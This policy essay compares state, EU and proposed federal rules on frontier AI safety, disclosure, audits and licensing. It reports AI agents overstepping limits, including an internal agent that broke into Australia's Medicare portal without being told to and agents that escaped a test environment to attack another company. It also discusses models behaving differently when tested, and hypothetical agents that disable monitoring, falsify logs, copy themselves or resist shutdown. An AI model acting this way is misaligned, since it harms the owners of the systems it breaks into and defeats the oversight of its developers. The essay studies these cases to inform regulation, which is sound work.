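| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

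### What developers publish and what they file

A large frontier developer in California must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if one is, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight.

The law sets no standard for the answers, but it requires the company to comply with whatever it has written. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every model for a month before release, and another promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate". If both release a model after a week of internal testing, the attorney general can sue the first developer for up to $1 million, but probably not the second. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise as little as it can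 without looking irresponsible.

New York tries to limit this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks identical, but New York's new AI office could use the words "in detail" to reject vague plans. In all three states, a company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public would see that the company had weakened an earlier promise, but possibly only after it had released the model in question.

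When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of outside involvement. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must explain why and keep the original for five years. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts such as the release date, the languages a model supports and its intended uses. Both groups must report serious incidents, but the fines in all three states apply only to large developers, so a startup with $400 million in revenue that hid an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

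California also protects some employees who report dangers. If an employee's job involves the risk of serious incidents, the developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. If a fired employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to the dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Employees who do other work have less protection. Older state law covers them if they report violations of the law, but a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law. Illinois has similar whistleblower rules, but New York's act has none.

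### The European code

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk.

The code covers more models and more kinds of harm than the state laws. Signatories must always assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers manipulation only if it leads to something like theft or murder, and it excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A company's assessment might therefore never cover a military accident with a frontier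 model, although war is one of the main ways AI could kill a great many people.

European signatories send their full model report to the Commission's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. Californian officials have no automatic right to a fuller release report than the one on the company's website. For someone worried about extinction, the European arrangement seems better, because a regulator can judge a test for biological weapons risk only by reading how the company ran it, and the company has good reasons not to publish those details.

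The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment. Because a single death qualifies, a user's suicide could count as a serious incident in Europe if a chatbot contributed to it. In California it would apparently count only if the developer had also lost control of the model. Similarly, if an AI agent tricked pensioners out of $10 million, that could count in Europe as serious harm to property, but it would be far below California's threshold of $1 billion.

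### An agent in a Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, an AI agent was researching medical spending for OpenAI. It was an internal system without the safeguards that public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password and retrieved both public and non-public files.

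Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach until nine days after the email was sent.

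OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept access to the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was still angry about the delay, which he called "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the hack might have compromised three other government systems.

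California's law was in force at the time, but New York's and Illinois's had not yet taken effect. All three define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same words. The table compares that definition with the known facts, though a court might interpret the words differently.

| What a developer must report | Did the Medicare breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (its trained parameters) that leads to death or injury | No. The agent took a government's files, and nobody took the model. |
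| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Probably not. An unsupervised cyberattack is on the list of dangerous conduct, but nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion or 50 serious injuries. |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI had arguably lost control of the agent, but nobody got hurt. |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not, unless OpenAI's logs show that the agent also concealed its actions from OpenAI. |

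Under these definitions, OpenAI probably had no duty to tell anyone in California that an AI agent had broken into a foreign government's computer without being instructed to. The European code does list cyberattacks, but it applies to models on the European market, and it is unclear whether it would cover an internal agent that attacked an Australian server.

If the breach had counted, California's 15-day limit would have required a report by August 27. The 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois would have required one by August 15, 26 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's record of it, because each limit runs only from when the developer learns what happened. Large developers have to describe how they identify incidents, but no state sets a deadline for finding them.

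Australia might not have benefited from a report anyway. Developers send incident reports to a state office, and in California the officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The list doesn't include foreign governments or victims. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include Australia's. A duty to warn the owner of any computer an agent breaks into would have helped Services Australia more than any of these rules.

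### Warning signs without victims

Committee staff listed the loss-of-control clause's requirement of death or bodily injury among the changes legislators made to reduce opposition. The requirement makes some sense in a law about accidents, because injuries are easy to recognize and requiring them keeps out trivial reports. But to protect against extinction, officials need to learn about failures while they are still harmless, so the requirement makes very little sense for that purpose.

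If a model copied itself to computers outside the company, and engineers found and deleted every copy the next day, the loss-of-control clause wouldn't apply because nobody was hurt. If a developer lost control of a model running a warehouse robot and the robot broke a worker's arm, the developer would have to report it. Yet officials would learn far more from the escape about whether people can keep advanced AI under control.

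The clause about deception does cover warning signs even when nobody is harmed. A developer would have to report an agent that switched off its monitoring during ordinary office work and then sent its supervisors false logs, if this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. But the developer makes that judgment first, and a company with a release planned for next week may not make it impartially. The developer could also argue that the word "deceptive" excludes an agent that got around its monitoring through a software flaw and made no attempt to hide it.

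Some limit is still reasonable, because too many reports would make the important ones hard to find. If one agent run in a million broke a rule, two billion runs would produce 2,000 reports. Officials could require developers to report within days whenever an agent got into outside computers without permission or kept running after someone tried to stop it, and to send only a quarterly count of lesser failures. Under such a rule, developers would have had to report both the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face promptly.

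New York could probably adopt something like this without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets the state's AI office consider additional reporting requirements. California has no comparable power. Its legislators removed a clause that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, can make rules only about which federal standards count as equivalent.

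In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had opposed the original bill (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### California's first year

The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first summary of incident reports until January 1, 2027, so the public doesn't yet know how many incidents developers have reported, if any. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due then too. Both will be anonymous and aggregated. If developers have filed only two or three reports, officials may have to leave out almost all the informative details to avoid identifying the company. New York's first summary will follow in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

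Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that dangers that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented. Models have exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. They still defend the law's approach, which lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence behind them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for future rules without halting AI development.

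Singer and colleagues add that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and must get better at evaluating models. The Medicare case supports the advice about incidents, because a law meant to collect evidence isn't working well if its definitions exclude one of the year's clearest pieces of evidence.

The published frameworks have been of some use. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to publish the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control, for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether or not the accusation is right, outsiders could make it because OpenAI had put its commitments in writing.

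Attorney General Rob Bonta had already announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August, and he served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The state calls OpenAI's models a "public nuisance," according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

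Prosecutors have long used public nuisance claims against targets ranging from polluters to noisy taverns, and such claims don't depend on SB 53. They can also achieve more, because a court that finds a public nuisance can order the defendant to stop, while under SB 53 the attorney general can seek a fine of at most $1 million per violation. It is too early to tell how the case will end, but it suggests that a disclosure law is most useful to officials who also have stronger powers.

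These events fit a prediction that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, made before the law took effect. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the group argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

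### Who checks the company's work

A developer chooses the tests for its own model, runs them, interprets the results and writes the summary. It also loses money if it concludes that the model is too dangerous to release. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) measured SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, and found that the law met them only partially or vaguely.

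Supporters can point out that all three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that employees in California and Illinois can report a dishonest summary. These rules would probably deter outright lies. They do less to prevent wishful thinking, such as a developer believing its model is safe after a weak test, because the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

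From 2028, Illinois requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require them to be read on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

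Under the bill, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its duties to write, follow and publish its framework, though Morrison Foerster describes these audits as safety audits of frontier models. If the framework calls for a test that a dangerous model would easily pass, the auditor checks that the company ran the test. The audit is still useful because the auditor must examine the developer's internal controls. An auditor who visited OpenAI after the Medicare breach might well have asked why nobody had noticed it for weeks. To find out whether the model itself is dangerous, someone independent has to test it, as the European code generally requires.

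Auditors also need expertise that few people outside the companies have. Among those who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, another person to OpenAI, and a third to California's Office of Emergency Services. Moves like these bring knowledge into government, but they also mean an auditor may be judging a former or future employer. The Illinois rule covers financial interests. The audit report must list other conflicts, but the rule doesn't necessarily prohibit them.

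Even an honest, independent test can fail if the model behaves differently during testing. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that refuses to help with a weapon only when the request looks like a test could pass every assessment in a developer's framework, and the published summary would be accurate but wouldn't show how the model behaves in real use.

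If regulators can't fully trust tests, they need incident reports that show small failures in ordinary use, outside staged situations. The state laws' narrow definition of an incident is therefore a more serious problem than it looks, because it leaves out most failures that haven't hurt anyone.

### Models that never leave the company

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal system. Under the state laws, a developer must publish a report only when it deploys a model, meaning it makes the model available to someone outside the company. The developer could use a more powerful model for its own research for years without publishing any test results.

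Committee staff warned that the most serious risks may emerge well before release, and developers' frameworks must cover the risks of internal use. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while in New York the state's office must agree to the change. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand more than the summary.

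Keeping risk assessments confidential hides an unreleased model's weaknesses from thieves and attackers, but oversight then depends on whether a few state employees can recognize a bad assessment.

Singer and colleagues warn that California also has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could greatly speed up progress. A company would have strong reasons to keep such a system to itself and use it to build the next one. On California's default schedule, officials could receive a report on a model that its developer had replaced two months earlier.

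## Whether disclosure and registration are enough if the risk is extinction

If a developer told California that it could no longer control one of its models, SB 53 would let officials share the report with other parts of government, but not order the company to switch the model off. People who take extinction seriously find that far too weak, while others may wonder why the company should have to report at all.

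The duty to report has a purpose even if the chance of extinction is zero. Under the state laws, catastrophic risk starts at about 50 deaths, and a cyberattack on hospitals could kill that many people without threatening humanity's survival. The objection that disclosure is too weak is more serious than the skeptics' doubts about extinction, because a warning doesn't help a government that can't act on it.

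One answer is to give governments the power to stop dangerous models. Another is to start with disclosure and add stronger powers depending on what it reveals. Some critics would rather keep extinction risk out of these rules because they expect that including it would add costs, give false reassurance and protect large companies.

### The September warnings

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Several people still at the company publicly agreed, Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the risk above 10 percent within a decade. AI stocks fell worldwide the following Monday after leaders of some of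 the largest AI companies called for slower development, Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*.

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill that would require developers to include a "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted slower and more careful lawmaking. The top Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The House had only four working days left before the election, and its Speaker planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centers.

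Representative Ro Khanna (2026) published a list of five demands:

- a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aircraft
- certification that a system can be contained, including kill switches and human permission for rewriting
- liability and compulsory insurance for AI agents on the open internet
- criminal penalties for releasing a model without a certificate
- hearings with researchers, and protection for whistleblowers

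Khanna's post attributed the 10 percent estimate to the researcher who had resigned, when it was someone else's. The error doesn't affect the proposals, which vary in how much they would do about extinction. Insurance could pay for damage like that done by the drug-price agent that shut down a pharmacy chain, but it couldn't compensate anyone after an extinction. Certifying containment is much more relevant. But the criminal penalties apply to release, so a company could still run an uncertified model on its own computers unless the certification requirement also covered internal use.

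Only the hearings and the whistleblower protections are mainly about information. The rest of the list treats disclosure as insufficient.

### Licenses and the power to block

The case for going beyond disclosure is older than these warnings. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues gave three reasons why the most capable models need special rules. Dangerous abilities can appear without anyone expecting or noticing them. Developers can't reliably prevent people from misusing a model after release. Models can also spread quickly, making safeguards easier to get around. The two dozen contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

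Each reason also shows a limit of disclosure. A developer can't report an ability it hasn't found, and publishing a description of a safeguard doesn't make the safeguard work. If a thousand people have already downloaded a dangerous model, an official who reads about it can't get the copies back.

Anderljung and colleagues therefore saw registration and reporting as only one of three building blocks of regulation. The others were safety standards and a way to make companies comply with them, such as an authority that can punish violations, or licenses for releasing models and perhaps for developing them. Under their standards, the result of a risk assessment would determine whether a company could release a model and with what safeguards. California's law leaves that decision to the company, which publishes a summary of its assessment.

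"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) is cautious about licensing and warns against both overregulation and moving too slowly. It also acknowledges that its definition of a frontier model isn't precise enough for a law.

Guha and colleagues doubt that licensing is workable. They argue that it is hard to define a standard that doesn't depend on how people will use a model, and that it would also be hard to supervise developers and enforce the license. An aircraft inspector knows that a plane is meant to fly, but the same language model may draft a lease and help with a virology experiment, and a safe error rate for one task can't serve as the standard for the other.

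This objection is much stronger for accuracy or fairness than for loss of control. A model that breaks out of its test environment is dangerous whether it is used to draft leases or write software, so a containment standard could apply to every use.

The lack of good enough tests is a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposals for a federal framework and found that their most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. Without those methods, an agency that opened next year could have no reliable way to decide which models to license.

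Because the tests are poor, it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a model behaves perfectly for a month of testing, but there are signs that it recognized many of the tests. Under a licensing law, an official can refuse approval because the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe. If the government can only block a model, the official must show that it is dangerous, and the same ambiguous results aren't enough. Price's argument about the burden of proof favors licensing in this case. But if no test could satisfy the official, a license requirement would amount to a ban, even if lawmakers didn't intend one.

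In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline, Scribner reports, and Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards. This lends some support to President Trump's statement in September that existing powers were adequate. It also shows that a stop can be temporary and lead to a safer product. But there was no mandatory national framework for AI companies, so another developer couldn't look up what would lead to the same treatment. A statute could add published criteria, a time limit and a right of appeal, which would restrain the government as well as the companies.

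### Stopping everyone at once

Blocking one model does little to slow the race to build the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some development over safety concerns and resumed it after adding safeguards, according to Scribner. A company that stops alone falls behind its competitors, so neither could wait long. The same applies to countries, and opponents of a halt argue that it would give China the lead.

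In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response. The act would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how far AI systems research and develop their own successors. This is a narrow measure, but governments would need that information to enforce any agreement to slow down.

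Courts can also order a company to stop, and California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI might lead to such an order. One advantage is that Congress wouldn't have to vote. But the order would bind only the company in the case, and a judge would have to decide technical questions that specialists still dispute. Executives would also have a reason to keep quiet about dangers if their public warnings became evidence in such suits.

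### The bills in Congress

Federal proposals have become much stronger since June. The first was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws, and Trahan agreed partly because of Mythos's cyberattack capabilities. The draft's frontier rules resemble California's. In *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the American Action Forum asks whether transparency and accountability are enough for risks of this kind.

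The two introduced the core of those rules, with emergency orders added, as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Meanwhile, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals: Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

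| Proposal | What it adds to disclosure | Effect on state frontier laws | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Audits and whistleblower protection | Overrides them for three years | Discussion draft; its core became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Outside verifiers; emergency orders to suspend a model | Overrides them | Introduced in the House; Trahan has since revised it |
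| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care; government auditors; power to block a release | Overrides those on certain risks | At a standstill in late September |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Outside verifiers; power to block; no binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger ones in place | Before the House, without Obernolte's formal support |
| MONITOR Act | Outside verifiers; approval required before release | Leaves stronger ones in place | Before the Senate |
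| SAFE AI Act | Government testers inside companies; safety standards; power to block; limits on the pace of progress | Leaves stronger ones in place | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The Senate draft would fix a weakness of the state laws, which mostly hold a company to whatever it has promised. Under a duty of care, a developer would have to take reasonable precautions even if its published plan were vague. The commerce secretary could ask for proof and send auditors to test the company's products. Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable". Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published no text by mid-September. The talks had stopped by the end of the month, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out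 in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing that OpenAI requested in 2023. But it would require approval only for release, so it might not have covered the internal agent that broke into the Medicare portal. The SAFE AI Act would have officials test models before internal or external use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. For someone worried about extinction, these are the most important powers in any of the bills. But apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of the act wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

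The U.S. House of Representatives' July *FRONTIER Act* (2026) used a different standard, which explicitly includes expected loss. Under it, a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose verifiers expect a model to bring $500 billion in benefits and see a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will kill all 340 million Americans. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $340 billion, so the model passes, though many people would refuse to take that risk for those benefits. The verifiers would also have to estimate the chance of extinction, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable a number for policy.

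### What happens to state law

The June draft's override would have reached well beyond frontier safety, covering state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though not their use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected it to displace a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking. Both laws address present harms. A bill concerned largely with catastrophe would therefore have weakened protections for artists and for people trying to spot fakes, which is more concrete evidence of crowding out than anything in the speeches of 2023.

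Trahan's office argued that the federal government could run transparency and audit rules better, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that the bill would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Carson has a good point as long as the risk is changing so quickly. New York's AI office can consider new reporting requirements after an incident like the Medicare breach, but Congress would have to vote again to correct a mistaken definition in a national law.

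According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July bill narrowed the override of state laws to transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The summary lists the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The bill would leave in place laws that protect minors and rules on how businesses use AI. By December, none of the three leading bills would displace stronger state laws.

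None of them has passed, and any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control Congress, and many said in September that they would act in 2027. Trump has suggested he wouldn't sign a bill that set new rules for AI, but his administration has become more demanding. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, and that the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

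### Rules that wait for a trigger

A government that isn't ready to license every model could start with disclosure and add stronger powers when the reports show a particular danger. This would give the reports a definite purpose and spare companies the stronger rules if the danger never appeared.

The July FRONTIER Act shows how a trigger might work. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain an independent verifier, which could read its unredacted records at any time. If the verifier decided that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days based on a preliminary finding. A final order would require a written finding and last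 up to 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to a federal court in Washington. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

This design has three strengths. Someone other than the developer can give the warning, the order can apply to a model the company never releases, and no restriction stays in force just because officials forgot to lift it.

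The wording of the trigger is less satisfactory. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", but those words describe the risk, not the disaster itself. A model with a small but material chance of causing a disaster in five years would arguably pose a present risk. A developer would surely argue that "imminent" means a matter of days. The court might have to settle the question in the middle of an emergency.

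Officials can't avoid the problem by calculating expected losses. Suppose a model earns $40 million a day, so a 45-day suspension costs $1.8 billion in sales. If a dangerous model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, stopping it saves $10 billion on average, and a suspension order is worthwhile if the alarm has at least an 18 percent chance of being right. Now suppose the disaster would kill every American. Stopping the model then saves $34 trillion on average, and an alarm would justify an order even if it had only a 1 in 19,000 chance of being right, so almost any complaint could justify suspending almost any model.

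A trigger aimed at extinction risk therefore needs to name events that people can recognize. These might include an agent copying itself to outside computers without permission, a system continuing to run after engineers try to stop it, or a system giving untrained testers working help with a dangerous pathogen. Such a trigger could apply before anyone is hurt, and officials would not have to agree on the probability of extinction.

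The response could also come in steps. A first escape might lead to outside testing within a week, and a second to a suspension of internal use. If every report risked an immediate shutdown, developers would have a strong reason not to report. In the example, a shutdown costs $1.8 billion. Under the July bill's fine of $1 million a day, hiding an incident for a year would cost $365 million, and only if somebody found out. The verifier's access to records makes incidents harder to hide, but a much larger fine for concealment would help more.

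The law must also require someone to decide. The July bill gives the verifier a deadline for referring a case, but the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no deadline for the secretary, who might be under pressure not to disrupt a major company. A better rule might automatically impose a short suspension after certain events and let the secretary lift it with published reasons.

Even a well-drafted trigger can work too slowly. OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach. If a verifier had learned of it the day OpenAI recorded it and used the full 72 hours, the secretary would have heard 57 days after the breach. An agent trying to spread could do a great deal in that time.

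The approach also assumes that small failures will come before large ones. The incidents of 2026 have made that more plausible. But a system that understood the trigger might behave well until it could no longer be stopped, and the reports up to then would be reassuring. Someone who thinks this is likely has good reason to prefer licensing or a halt to waiting for evidence.

### The case for leaving extinction out

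Guha and colleagues see an uncanny resemblance between the debate about AI and an earlier scare about biotechnology. In 2010 a team led by the biologist Craig Venter announced what Venter called the first life form to come out of a computer. Congress held a hearing, and commentators worried that amateurs would build plagues at home. A later study found that most of these amateurs were still learning the basics of biotechnology. Guha and colleagues warn that people tend to demand regulation of whatever they dread most.

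The comparison is a useful caution, but it was stronger when it was written in 2024. The amateurs of 2010 mostly couldn't do what people feared. In 2026, AI agents belonging to one of the best-funded developers in the world escaped from a test environment and attacked another company.

Cost is a more practical objection, and it leads to the argument that regulation protects large firms. Suppose a set of reports and audits costs any developer $20 million a year, or $60 million over three years. That is about 0.1 percent of spending for a company that spends $50 billion on AI in that time, but 6 percent for one that spends $1 billion. Guha and colleagues ask whether licensing would be anticompetitive and strengthen the companies already in the market. Licensing delays could also have this effect, because an established company can keep selling its approved model while a newcomer waits for a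 decision.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that it does not burden small companies. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says that tying coverage to large research spending lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Most duties in the July version apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so few startups would face them. The objection that rules hold back small companies is also weaker against disclosure than against licensing, because under disclosure a newcomer can release its model the day it publishes its report. The models that the Commerce Department took offline in June belonged to Anthropic, not to a small competitor.

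But exempting small companies to spare them paperwork means accepting a risk that could grow every year. Developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computation, so a smaller company might eventually train a dangerous model without meeting the July bill's thresholds. The bill would let officials raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them to cover such a company.

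Critics also fear that regulation would falsely reassure people. Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, and it applies to a register too, since people may assume that officials have approved the models on it. Clearly labeling entries as unchecked would help. The danger is greater with a license, because an official has approved the model, possibly based on a test that a dangerous model could pass. This concern is therefore a reason to be careful with licensing until better tests exist, but only a weak reason to keep extinction out of a disclosure law.

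Whether lawmakers consider extinction when drafting a bill affects what companies have to report, though they could leave it out of their speeches without losing much. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft in Congress dropped the states' requirement that a loss of control cause actual harm before a developer must report it, and no longer limited catastrophic risk to a single incident. Unfortunately, it also dropped the duty to report a model that deceives its developer. The July bill restored that duty and still counted loss of control without injury, but it brought back the single-incident limit. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Medicare breach under the July bill's definition, but the gradual loss of human control that Kasirzadeh describes would still fall outside it.
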